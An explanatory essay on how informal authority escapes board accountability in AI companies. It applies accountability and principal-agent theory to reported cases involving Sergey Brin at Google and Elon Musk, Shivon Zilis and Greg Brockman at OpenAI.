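# Informal authority and board accountability in AI companies

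## How authority and accountability can come apart

Informal authority is the ability to get decisions made one's way without having the right to make them. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, given by a law, a charter, a contract or a post. All organisations have some of each. Usually the same people hold both, and they answer for what they decide. A head of engineering, for example, settles engineering questions and loses the job if enough of those decisions turn out badly. In companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), different people have sometimes held the two, because a founder, an investor, an adviser or a sought-after researcher can draw staff, money and computing power towards a favoured project without being formally responsible for it. Outsiders who want these companies to behave well mostly look to their boards, but a board can hold to account only people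 over whom it has some power.

Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, no longer has an executive title there. In *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Kenrick Cai (2026) reported for Reuters that Brin had nonetheless been influencing how the company trains Gemini, its main AI model. Cai wrote that Brin had used his "implicit power" as co-founder to push resources towards areas such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human intervention. This account of Brin's power over resources rests on one anonymous source, and Google declined to answer Reuters's questions about his recent involvement. If this account is right, Brin was doing part of a manager's work. A manager who moves resources between projects has to justify the move to someone more senior and can lose their post over it, but Brin has no such post to lose.

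Such a case lacks accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considered the possibility of consequences essential, even if the forum never imposes any, because without it the actor is only supplying information. Openness alone is also not enough. If a company published every message a founder sent to its staff, there would still be no accountability if no particular body had the task of questioning the founder about them. Bovens did count informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation, and by that standard hardly anyone in public life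 is wholly unaccountable. Inside a company the strongest consequence is removal, and company law specifies fairly exactly who may remove whom.

### Who can remove whom

Most companies have a chain of command that ends with the shareholders. Managers answer to more senior managers through reporting lines, which let one employee direct, assess and discipline another. These lines lead up to the chief executive, whom the board of directors appoints and can dismiss. The shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out.

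Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose *General Corporation Law* sets out much of this chain. Under that law, the board manages the company's business or directs those who manage it, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board determine how officers such as the chief executive are chosen and how long they serve. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the entire board, without giving a reason.

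Shareholders' power to remove directors without cause, meaning without some serious failing, has exceptions. If directors serve staggered terms, so that only some seats come up for election each year, shareholders can normally remove a director only for cause. If one class of shares elects particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause. If shareholders may cast all their votes for a single candidate, a minority large enough to elect a director that way can also block that director's removal without cause, unless the whole board is being removed.

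Directors of a Delaware company cannot remove each other from the board. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the Delaware Court of Chancery restated this rule in *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which it struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk a company's board. So a board can fire a chief executive who is also a director, but only the shareholders can remove that person from the board.

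Votes need not follow ownership either. According to the campaign group Revolving Door Project's *Sergey Brin* profile, Brin owns about 3% of the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, yet he and his co-founder Larry Page together control over 53% of its votes. Two people in that position stand above the board whether or not they hold any post beneath it. (The law does not ignore them entirely: the Delaware statute provides for claims of breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act with care and loyalty, against controlling shareholders as well as against directors and officers.)

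A nonprofit has no shareholders above its board. Under the Delaware Code, a nonprofit corporation's members take the place of stockholders unless the charter says otherwise. Many nonprofits have no members apart from the directors. In that case the board fills its own vacancies and, if the bylaws allow, a majority of directors can remove a colleague, which the directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot do. A state attorney general can take a charity to court but has no vote in its affairs. Founders who want an organisation to put its purpose before profit have a good reason to choose this form, since no investor can replace the directors for doing so. But the directors then answer mainly to one another, and a director who loses an argument in the boardroom cannot appeal to shareholders.

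### Aghion and Tirole's model of real authority

A right to decide gives people little control if they do not know enough to use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) began with the common observation that shareholders have limited control over boards, that top executives may dominate those boards, and that the executives often approve whatever their divisions send up. They called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Someone who has real authority without the right to decide has informal authority in the sense given above, which Aghion and Tirole attributed solely to one party knowing more than the other.

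Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who works for the principal. One of their examples is a board of directors and its management, so we can call them the board and the executive. Several projects are available, and at first they all look alike. One would bring the board the highest profit. One, possibly the same one, would bring the executive the highest private benefit, such as perks, new skills, better career prospects or less work. Each side decides how much effort to spend on learning about the projects. That effort reveals either everything about every project or nothing, and more effort makes success more likely. The executive then makes a recommendation and the board chooses.

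If the board knows what the projects are worth, it picks the one it likes best and doesn't need the executive's advice. If only the executive knows, he recommends the project he likes best and the board approves it. Approval is rational even though the board knows the executive has his own interests, because the project will on average benefit the board somewhat, while refusing it yields nothing. If neither knows, no project is chosen, because some are bad enough that picking one at random would be worse than picking none.

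The board's expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of its own effort, is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB

where

- B is the profit from the project the board likes best;
- E is the probability that the board learns what the projects are worth;
- e is the probability that the executive learns it;
- α (alpha) is the congruence between the two, meaning the fraction of B that the board can expect when the executive's favourite goes ahead. It is above 0 and at most 1.

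In the simplest version only two projects are worth considering, and α is then the probability that board and executive favour the same one.

Suppose the board is busy and the executive is not, so E = 0.2 and e = 0.8, and their interests overlap moderately (α = 0.6).

| What happens | Probability | Board's benefit in that case | Contribution to the expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board knows, and its choice prevails | 0.20 | B | 0.200B |
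| Only the executive knows, and his choice prevails | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.6B on average | 0.384B |
| Neither knows, and nothing happens | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.584B |

The executive's choice prevails more than three times as often as the board's, although the board could overrule him every time. In the two-project version, the board would have made the same choice in 60% of the cases where the executive's choice prevails. In the rest, about 26% of all cases, the board approves a project when it would have chosen another if it had known more.

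The board could inform itself better, but in the model this gives the executive less reason to investigate projects. He investigates for the chance of getting his own favourite approved, and he has that chance only when the board is ignorant. Extra effort is therefore worth (1 − E)b to him, where E is the probability that the board is informed and b is his private benefit from the project he likes best. If the board raised E from 0.2 to 0.6, the value of that effort would fall by half, from 0.8b to 0.4b. Aghion and Tirole even show that a superior does best with somewhat too many subordinates to supervise properly, because the overload makes a promise not to interfere believable.

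If the board instead gives the executive the right to decide, its expected benefit becomes eαB + (1 − e)EB, which at the same values is 0.52B, less than before. Having the right motivates the executive to learn more, but with E unchanged, his e would have to rise from 0.8 to above 0.96 for the board to benefit from the change. On these numbers, the board does better by keeping the right, even though it seldom uses it.

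In the model, the executive also has a motive to keep the board ignorant. If he shares early information that would make the board's own investigation easier, the board is more likely to decide for itself, and he can then expect only a fraction β (beta) of his private benefit. Keeping quiet preserves his chance e of getting the full benefit whenever the board fails to learn. He therefore gains from sharing only if β is greater than e. In the two-project version β equals α, so in the example, where β is 0.6 and e is 0.8, he would keep the information to himself. Moderately different interests and a good command of the subject are enough for this to happen, even if he is not unusually dishonest.

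Several other conditions shift real authority to subordinates while formal authority stays where it is. One is urgency, because a superior in a hurry makes only a cursory check. A superior may also cultivate a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. Having several superiors can have the same effect, if each leaves the checking to the others or if the subordinate can play them off against one another. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before taking an interest usually end up having to approve the annual report. A part-time board could similarly end up having to approve the release of an AI model when rivals are about to release theirs.

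The model omits some things that are important in AI companies. One is that staff can quit. Aghion and Tirole saw no need for an "exit option" because, in the basic version, the superior never chooses anything that leaves the subordinate worse off than if nothing had happened. They note that quitting enters naturally once the superior's favourite project could seriously harm the subordinate. That variant is more realistic for a company whose main asset is the skill of people its competitors would gladly hire. An executive who can leave, and whose colleagues might follow, has influence over even a fully informed board, so E overstates how often the board gets its way. The model also places the executive below the board, which leaves no obvious place for a founder, investor or adviser outside the hierarchy whose influence comes from votes, money or prestige.

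### Freeman on leaders whom nobody chose

In Aghion and Tirole's account, the board can take back the executive's real authority at any time by learning enough to decide for itself. Jo Freeman's essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972) describes power that nobody had granted and nobody could take back. Freeman was writing about the women's liberation movement, in which many groups prided themselves on having no leaders and no structure.

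Freeman argued that a structureless group cannot exist. People who meet for any length of time have different talents and backgrounds, and they will divide up tasks, power and resources somehow. A group can choose only whether its structure is formal. Without formal rules, decisions still follow rules, but only a few people know them. Those few are generally friends who talk outside meetings, listen to each other more attentively in them, and consult one another before anything is decided. Freeman added that this is not a conspiracy, since their friendship and their political involvement would each probably exist without the other. The circle admits newcomers based on background, personality and spare time, which have little to do with competence.

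She concluded of such people that "Their power was not given to them; it cannot be taken away." She allowed that informal structures can do very useful things, and that people who want to keep their influence will usually try to use it responsibly, but the group cannot compel them to. She made the same point about the movement's "stars", the women whom journalists treated as its spokespeople. The movement had not appointed them and so could not dismiss them, and when other members attacked them for their prominence, the stars felt less obliged to the movement than before. In her view, formal structure does not abolish the informal structure, but it keeps it from having "predominant control" and gives the other members some means of challenging it.

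Not everyone in the movement agreed with Freeman. In her reply, *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), published in the journal *Black Rose*, Cathy Levine accepted that Freeman had written in good faith but called her article destructive and rejected its attack on leaderless groups. Freeman also observed only one movement and measured nothing, so her essay is better evidence of how power that no one can remove arises than of how often it does. Unlike a discussion group, a company has a formal structure from the day it incorporates, so her argument applies only to people whose influence does not depend on their place in that structure. It fits poorly for an executive who has gained control by knowing more than the board, because the board can still dismiss him. It fits much better for a founder whom the staff follow out of respect, or a friend whom the chief executive calls before every large decision.

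### What informal authority is good for

However, the economists Gibbons and Henderson cite a long tradition in the study of organisations which holds that formal hierarchy and informal relations are too intertwined to understand separately. They note that some scholars in that tradition go further and argue that high-performing organisations rely especially heavily on informal understandings.

People inside AI companies most readily mention speed as the benefit of informal authority. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in the 2025 essay *Reflections on OpenAI* that a handful of people there would typically start a project without asking permission, and that a team would quickly form around it if it showed promise. Three or four separate prototypes of Codex, the company's coding tool, were circulating before OpenAI decided to push for a launch. French-Owen thought that the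 best ideas tended to win and that skill at office politics counted for less than it might elsewhere. The essay also describes drawbacks. Gizmodo reported that when French-Owen arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, he learned there was none, and that treating each researcher as a "mini-executive" led to duplicated work.

Informal authority can also let experts help outside their own teams. Reporting lines give decisions to whoever holds the post, who may not be the person who understands the problem. An expert who can work across teams may fix in an afternoon a problem that a formal request would take weeks to reach. Demis Hassabis, then head of the laboratory Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" on Gemini and that the hands-on return of Google's founders had been fantastic to see. His praise is weaker evidence because an executive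 is unlikely to complain in public about two people who together control most of the parent company's votes. Still, a founder with deep technical knowledge and no department to defend could plausibly help several teams at once.

Freeman herself specified four conditions under which an unstructured group works well. The task must be narrow and specific. The group must be small, with members alike enough to understand each other easily. Everyone must communicate constantly, which limits the group to about five people, or to 10 or 15 if it consists of overlapping subgroups. More than one member must be able to do each job, so that no one is indispensable. A few engineers building a prototype meet most of these conditions, but a laboratory with hundreds of specialists and a fixed supply of chips meets almost none of them. An unauthorised prototype is also easy to drop, while a decision about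 where most of the computing power goes, or whether a model is ready for release, is much harder to undo. The benefits of informal authority are clearest for small, reversible decisions, and nearly all of French-Owen's examples are of that kind.

### Four questions to ask of any case

Freeman's remedies were for groups that could still choose their own structure. She wanted them to give specific tasks to specific people, make those people answer to whoever had selected them, spread and rotate authority, and share information and resources widely. In an established company, one first has to find out what the current arrangement is, mostly by asking four questions about a person with influence: where the influence comes from, whom the person answers to, who can remove the person, and what record the influence leaves.

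What could check a person's influence depends on its source. A board can match superior knowledge by learning more, but that won't help it against someone who holds a majority of the votes or can credibly threaten to leave with half the staff. Influence is also hard to observe directly. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom decisions benefit, how often superiors overrule a person (allowing for proposals that nobody makes because refusal is certain), and whom others in the organisation court. Freeman's similar test was to find out whose approval people seek before they decide.

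A person is accountable to someone if there is a forum in Bovens's sense, one that can demand reasons and act when they are bad. An organisation chart may mislead about this, because someone who is supposed to judge a colleague in one role may report to that colleague in another. It also matters what a person can be removed from. Dismissal ends a job, but it does not cancel the person's shares and may do little to weaken the loyalty of former colleagues.

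The Delaware Code requires every corporation to have an officer who records the proceedings of directors' and stockholders' meetings, but it doesn't require a record of private messages, conversations after a meeting or a founder's speech to staff. Evidence of informal authority therefore tends to emerge late and by chance, through leaks and lawsuits. Most of what the public knows about Brin's part in Gemini comes from people who spoke to Cai on condition of anonymity. Far more is known about OpenAI because private messages were entered into evidence and executives testified under oath in the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*, though many of those witnesses had an interest in how the events were portrayed.

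## Elon Musk, Shivon Zilis and OpenAI, 2016 to 2023

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015 and co-chaired its board with Sam Altman. He resigned in February 2018, leaving him with no post or vote there. But Shivon Zilis, an AI investor who worked for Musk's other companies, stayed at OpenAI for another five years, first as an adviser and from 2020 as a director. Musk, Zilis, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all testified in *Musk v. Altman*.

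### An adviser who also worked for Musk

Zilis testified that Brockman first offered her the job of chief operating officer. According to Local News Matters, she thought an organisation without products did not need one, and offered instead to advise it unpaid for 10 hours a week. She began in 2016 and met Musk through the work. From 2017 she also worked for him at Tesla, SpaceX and the brain-implant company Neuralink, for what she said was 80 to 100 hours a week. *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*, Lopatto's openly hostile account of her testimony, reports that Zilis described her job for Musk as covering his "entire AI portfolio", in which she included OpenAI. In court, Musk called her his "chief of staff", a title she rejects.

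In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders wanted far more money than they expected donors to give. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, hoped to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would need up to $10 billion of hardware. The founders began to discuss a for-profit company, and Zilis carried messages between Musk and the other three. "Candidly they were kind of bad at speaking together sometimes," she told the court (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*). Both sides were open about this arrangement. Brockman texted notes to her about a meeting with Musk the same day it took place, and Musk copied her into emails to the other founders.

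Zilis did not tell both sides everything. On August 20, 2017, she wrote that OpenAI would probably realise that week that its next $5 million was on hold, and warned that the news would have a "big psychological impact". Musk did not tell Brockman and Sutskever about the freeze until September 1, according to Lopatto. Musk also seems to have suggested that Zilis and two other aides, Sam Teller and Jared Birchall, join the nonprofit's board so that he would control it. Zilis wrote to Teller that she had not shared this idea with the OpenAI team. Anyone negotiating for Musk would keep his plans confidential, but Zilis also advised OpenAI, and the other founders could not tell whether she was keeping quiet as Musk's negotiator or as OpenAI's adviser.

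### Musk's bid for control

Musk's influence at OpenAI had rested partly on money from the start. KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse quote a November 2015 text in which Sutskever worried that the work would become very stressful and that this would be hard to stop with Musk "bankrolling" it. Musk testified that he gave $38 million, though OpenAI's lawyers argued that the gifts were not legally his because the money had passed through intermediaries such as donor-advised funds. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put its total charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133 million, so $38 million was a little under 30% of the total. A donor of that size can threaten to stop giving, whatever vote he has on the board.

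Musk also wanted formal authority in the planned for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published a selection of emails and texts from the negotiations while it was fighting him in court. Zilis texted Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50–60% of the shares. Altman testified that Musk had at first suggested 90%. Musk wanted to be chief executive as well. In an email of September 13, 2017, he proposed a board with three seats for the other founders and four for an investment round in which he would hold a large majority. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members.

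Four seats would have been a majority on a board of seven but only a quarter of a board of 16, and Musk called a quarter his minimum. But his email also said that adding or removing a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. Any two directors could therefore have blocked a newcomer, so four directors loyal to Musk could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked, and the other three could not have removed them. Musk said he expected to lose control, but the others would have had no way to make that happen. He thought the point would hardly matter, because in his experience boards of sensible people almost never fight over a single vote.

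Zilis told Birchall, who managed Musk's money, that the other founders would not go ahead "without a guarantee to switch away from him having control". On September 20 Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and that he might keep it whatever he intended now. They admitted that they had come close to agreeing and had held back their worries for fear of losing him. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they thought a company really on course to build AGI would matter much more than any individual. If they were right, threatening to quit becomes less effective as a company gets closer to its goal.

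Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. They could start something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was paying for them "to create a startup". Testifying in 2026, he acknowledged that he had sought control. He said he had expected his share to fall below 50% "probably within a few years", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). Altman testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children.

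### Staying "close and friendly"

After the talks failed, Musk proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, and the others refused. On January 31, 2018, he wrote that he would do much more if OpenAI fixed its problems, and would otherwise withdraw almost entirely. He would not accept a situation in which "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality". His resignation from the board took effect on February 21.

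On February 16 Zilis texted Musk to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing" or start to pull away. She added that trust was about to become tricky and asked for guidance on "how to do right by you". According to *How Shivon Zilis Operated as Elon Musk's OpenAI Insider*, Musk answered "Close and friendly" and said he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. When a lawyer asked him about this in court, he said he had "wanted to know what's going on". Musk was still a director at the time of the exchange, though some reports date it to after his departure. As a director he had a claim to information, but Zilis was clearly asking about the period when he would no longer have one.

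Two months later, on April 23, Zilis emailed Musk about OpenAI's fundraising and its progress on an AI that played video games. She wrote that she had moved most of her time to Neuralink and Tesla but could "pull more hours back to OpenAI oversight" if he preferred. So Musk had a say in how much time OpenAI's own adviser gave it. In Bovens's terms, he was her forum, since he could ask what she was doing and could give her jobs or take them away, but nobody at OpenAI could ask him for an explanation.

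Zilis testified that her text needed context, because the founders were going through a "weird half-breakup". Cross-examination by Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, revealed that she had not remembered this context at her deposition, the sworn questioning before trial. A better point in her favour is that OpenAI's leaders kept sharing information with Musk themselves. In December 2018 Altman sent him an update on research plans and on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and in March 2019 he sent a draft announcement of the new for-profit arm. Musk could probably have learned some of what Zilis told him by asking OpenAI's leaders.

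### A director from 2020 to 2023

Altman invited Zilis to join the board in 2020. She testified that she accepted because few people in the world were interested in pursuing AGI for the benefit of humanity. Altman and Brockman had dealt with her as Musk's go-between for years, so they knew about her work for him.

In 2021 Zilis had twins with Musk. She had signed a confidentiality agreement and did not tell the board. In July 2022 a Business Insider reporter told her that the outlet was about to publish the story. She testified that she then told Altman and Brockman, but Brockman remembered learning it from the news. He testified that she told him she had conceived by IVF and that her relationship with Musk was "entirely platonic". In court she also described a brief romantic relationship with Musk years earlier. According to Brockman, some directors wanted her off the board, but he and Altman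 persuaded them that she could keep her ties to Musk separate from her work for OpenAI. The directors made a deliberate decision about her seat, but only after a journalist had forced the disclosure.

OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that Zilis had been a covert channel to Musk, even years after he left. They highlighted messages that appeared to show her keeping him informed of OpenAI's decisions (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was a director. When a lawyer asked whether funnelling information to him was part of her job on the board, she answered, "Certainly not" (California Insider, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). She said her allegiance was to the best outcome of AI for humanity.

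The clearest messages in which Zilis passes on or holds back information date from 2017 and 2018, before she was a director. For her years on the board, the case against her rests more on inference. Lopatto disbelieved her denial because Zilis had children with Musk, saw him every week and had favoured him in the earlier messages. These are fair grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove that she passed on any particular board paper or decision. Both sides also had something to gain from their version. OpenAI was arguing that Musk had sued too late, and evidence that he had known its plans all along would support that argument. Zilis worked for Musk and had been a plaintiff in the suit until she asked to leave it.

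Zilis's record on the board offers some evidence of how independent her judgement was. In 2023 she voted to approve the contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and gained greater rights to some of its intellectual property. Musk later made that contract central to his lawsuit, so she was evidently not voting to suit the position he took in court. But her opinion later moved towards his. Gold reports in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* that Zilis testified her view of OpenAI changed after Musk criticised the investment and after Microsoft's chief executive helped restore Altman to his job in November 2023.

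The other decision concerned a large energy supply agreement with Helion Energy, a company that had not yet shown it could generate power from nuclear fusion at scale. Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in Helion, which they disclosed, and neither voted. Zilis testified that the proposal still struck her as "super out of left field" and as a "major bet on a speculative technology". A good director would have such doubts about a deal that might enrich the two top executives. Her doubts are evidence that she was independent of Altman, but they don't show that she was independent of Musk. By the time she testified, doubts about Altman's candour also helped Musk's case.

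Zilis left the board in early 2023. In her deposition, she said Altman phoned to tell her he had heard Musk was starting a competitor, and she replied that, if so, it was time to resign. By her account, she resigned before the board had to consider her position a second time. OpenAI's lawyers alleged that she had known of Musk's plans before they were public. She texted a friend that there was "nothing to be done" when the father of her children started a rival that would recruit from OpenAI. Peterson, in *Shivon Zilis, Musk Associate, Leaves OpenAI Board*, identified her at the time as Neuralink's director of operations. She was one of several directors who left that year, so a smaller board decided on Altman's removal in November.

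### What the court decided

Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024 and eventually made 26 claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them before trial, including claims of self-dealing and of breach of fiduciary duty to OpenAI. Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman reached the jury. In the first, breach of charitable trust, Musk alleged that they had diverted assets held for a charitable purpose. In the second, unjust enrichment, he alleged that they had profited in a way that the law should reverse. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He asked the court to unwind the for-profit business, remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership posts, and make the defendants give up as much as $150 billion. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it purely nonprofit and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor.

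On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The statute of limitations gave Musk two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. The news site Devtake lists August 5, 2021 and August 5, 2022 among the cut-off dates, which fits a suit filed in August 2024. Musk had testified that he could not have sued earlier because the real breach came only with the Microsoft deal of 2023. After the verdict he said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

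The court therefore left the questions about governance open. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) pointed out. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. Zilis was a witness, not a defendant, so nobody asked the jurors whether she had broken her duties as a director. OpenAI also raised the defence of "unclean hands", under which Musk's own misconduct would bar his claims, and cited his efforts to hire away its staff for a rival. The jurors never reached that defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, although it would have come closest to testing what Musk and Zilis had discussed in February 2018.

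### Which rule would have caught the conflict

A duty to disclose would have helped somewhat. Altman and Brockman already knew that Zilis worked for Musk, but a rule that made directors declare close personal ties and any understanding about passing on information could have brought the 2018 texts to the board in 2020 and the news about the children in 2021. Such a rule relies on the director to report herself, though, in this case against a confidentiality agreement. Disclosure also achieves little if the people who hear it are not impartial. When the directors learned about the children, they kept her on the advice of two colleagues who had worked with her for years, one of them a friend since 2013. The texts might have worried the directors more, because they directly concerned OpenAI's information.

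Recusal, or staying out of a decision in which one has an interest, suits a conflict over a single deal. Altman and Brockman could abstain on Helion because their interest lay in one contract. Musk was competing with OpenAI for researchers and had views on its whole direction, so Zilis would have had to abstain on most major decisions. Abstaining from a vote also doesn't stop a director from reading board papers. An ordinary recusal rule might have kept her out of the Microsoft vote, which is some of the best evidence that she thought for herself, without preventing the leak that OpenAI's lawyers alleged. To prevent leaks, the rule would also have had to keep her from documents and discussions, leaving her unable to do much of a director's job.

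A ban on dual roles would have worked earliest, because enforcing it required only facts that Altman and Brockman knew in 2020 and no questions about anyone's private life. Its effect would have depended heavily on its wording. A ban on working for a rival AI laboratory might not have covered Neuralink, and in that case would have applied only once Musk founded his own laboratory, xAI, in 2023, when Zilis resigned anyway. A ban on working for any company controlled by a competitor of OpenAI would have kept her off the board from the start, since Musk had told OpenAI's staff in February 2018 that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. But the board would then have lacked a director who knew the field well and had doubts about Helion.

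Even that ban would not have covered the exchange of February 2018, because Zilis was then an unpaid adviser and rules for directors did not apply to her. OpenAI would have needed a confidentiality agreement with its advisers, and someone other than Musk's friends and co-founders to enforce it.

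## Greg Brockman at OpenAI: a board member who reported to a manager

Zilis's conflict of interest came from her work for someone outside OpenAI. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, worked only for the company, but in 2022 and 2023 he held two conflicting positions there. As president he reported to a manager, and as chairman of the board he helped oversee that manager's boss.

Brockman reported to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #12*. Murati reported to Sam Altman, the chief executive, who answered to the board. Brockman chaired the board, so the reporting line led back to him.

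### Why Murati could not discipline him

Brockman chaired OpenAI's board while working two levels below the chief executive it appointed. Murati, who managed him and reported to the chief executive, had no board seat. Employees often sit on boards, but Brockman's position differed from two familiar cases. Chief executives usually have a seat, but they have no manager other than the board. German law reserves seats for staff on large companies' supervisory boards, but a staff representative is one member among many.

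If Murati had told Brockman to leave a project to the team she had assigned to it, he could have asked Altman to overrule her. Altman could have backed Murati, but even an impartial chief executive would have had a reason to avoid siding against a co-founder who chaired the only body that could dismiss him.

If Altman sided with Brockman, Murati could appeal only to the board. By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members, three of them employees: Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors could not outvote the employees, so Murati would have needed the support of Sutskever or of one of the two men she was complaining about.

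Dismissing Brockman would not have solved the problem either. A technology chief may well have no right to dismiss a president, who is an officer of the company. Even if Altman had dismissed him for her, Brockman would have kept his board seat and gone on overseeing Altman.

By Hagey's account, Murati ran into most of these obstacles. She told the board that Brockman went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. When she criticised Altman, he responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If that is right, the chief executive was discouraging her from appealing to the board, the only appeal she had left. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), which summarises Hagey's book *The Optimist*, adds that Murati blamed years of dysfunction on Altman's management style. So she held Altman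 largely responsible for Brockman going around her, with some reason, since an employee can go over a manager's head only if the person above is willing to listen.

Sworn testimony supports part of this account. In a video shown at the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Murati said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Those remarks concern Altman, while the claim that Brockman reported to her and went around her rests on Hagey's reporting. Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board to justify his removal more fully, as The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported. She may have wanted the directors to repair a working arrangement rather than dismiss anyone.

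A document that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors in 2023 is consistent with Murati's story, but it is mostly her own account at second hand. One passage, headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", mentions a third person's presence at Murati's meetings with Altman. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots had come from Murati, including one of texts between Brockman and Altman.

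### What Brockman contributed

Brockman's colleagues have long valued him as an engineer. The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner* (2026) quotes an early description of him as an "engineering workhorse" who pushed to build the large systems that train AI models. Its reporter, Hayden Field, said employees respect him and see him as someone who makes things happen. Training a large model depends on chips, data and code that different teams maintain, so a fault may not be any single manager's responsibility. A founder who can read all the code, and whom nobody will turn away, may find such a fault sooner than a committee would.

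It was also not necessarily improper for Brockman to talk to Altman. The two had run OpenAI together since 2015, before Murati joined, and a chairman needs to speak with the chief executive to do his job well. Murati objected to his going through Altman, whether or not he was right about the projects, and he may often have been right.

Even so, the arrangement caused a problem no matter who was right. Once staff know that a founder can get a manager's decisions reversed, they have a reason to check with the founder before acting on them, yet the manager still has to answer for the schedule and the results. Aghion and Tirole's point about subordinates who play one superior off against another applies here, except that Brockman also sat on the board that oversaw his superiors.

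Another senior colleague had objected to Brockman before Murati did. In the same document, Sutskever wrote that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. In his deposition on October 1, 2025, Sutskever said he did not know the conditions precisely but thought they were unfair, and that Altman should have rejected them outright. This counts somewhat in Brockman's favour, because Sutskever had written a memo criticising him. It also suggests that Altman tended to leave disputes about Brockman unsettled.

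### The Brockman memo

That memo is separate from the 52-page one on Altman. Sutskever testified that he had drafted a "similar" document critical of Brockman and sent it to the board, and that his lawyers still had a copy. Musk's lawyers complained that they had learned of it only that day. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's lawyers had known about it for some time and never asked for it.

A judge ordered Sutskever to hand over the memo, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk*. Musk then asked the court to begin contempt proceedings against Sutskever. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson declined because the earlier order had set no firm deadline, but told Sutskever to produce the memo by November 5, 2025 unless he obtained a stay, according to CTech. Neither the testimony nor these rulings reveal what Sutskever accused Brockman of.

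One allegation about Brockman is public because Sutskever put it in the memo on Altman. Sutskever wrote that, as he understood it, Brockman had been "essentially fired" from Stripe, the payments company where he was chief technology officer before OpenAI. When Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked for the source, Sutskever said Murati had told him. He said he had fully believed her and had not checked with Brockman because "It didn't occur to me." He told Eddy he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. The allegation is therefore unverified hearsay, and The Verge says simply that Brockman left Stripe in 2015 to co-found OpenAI.

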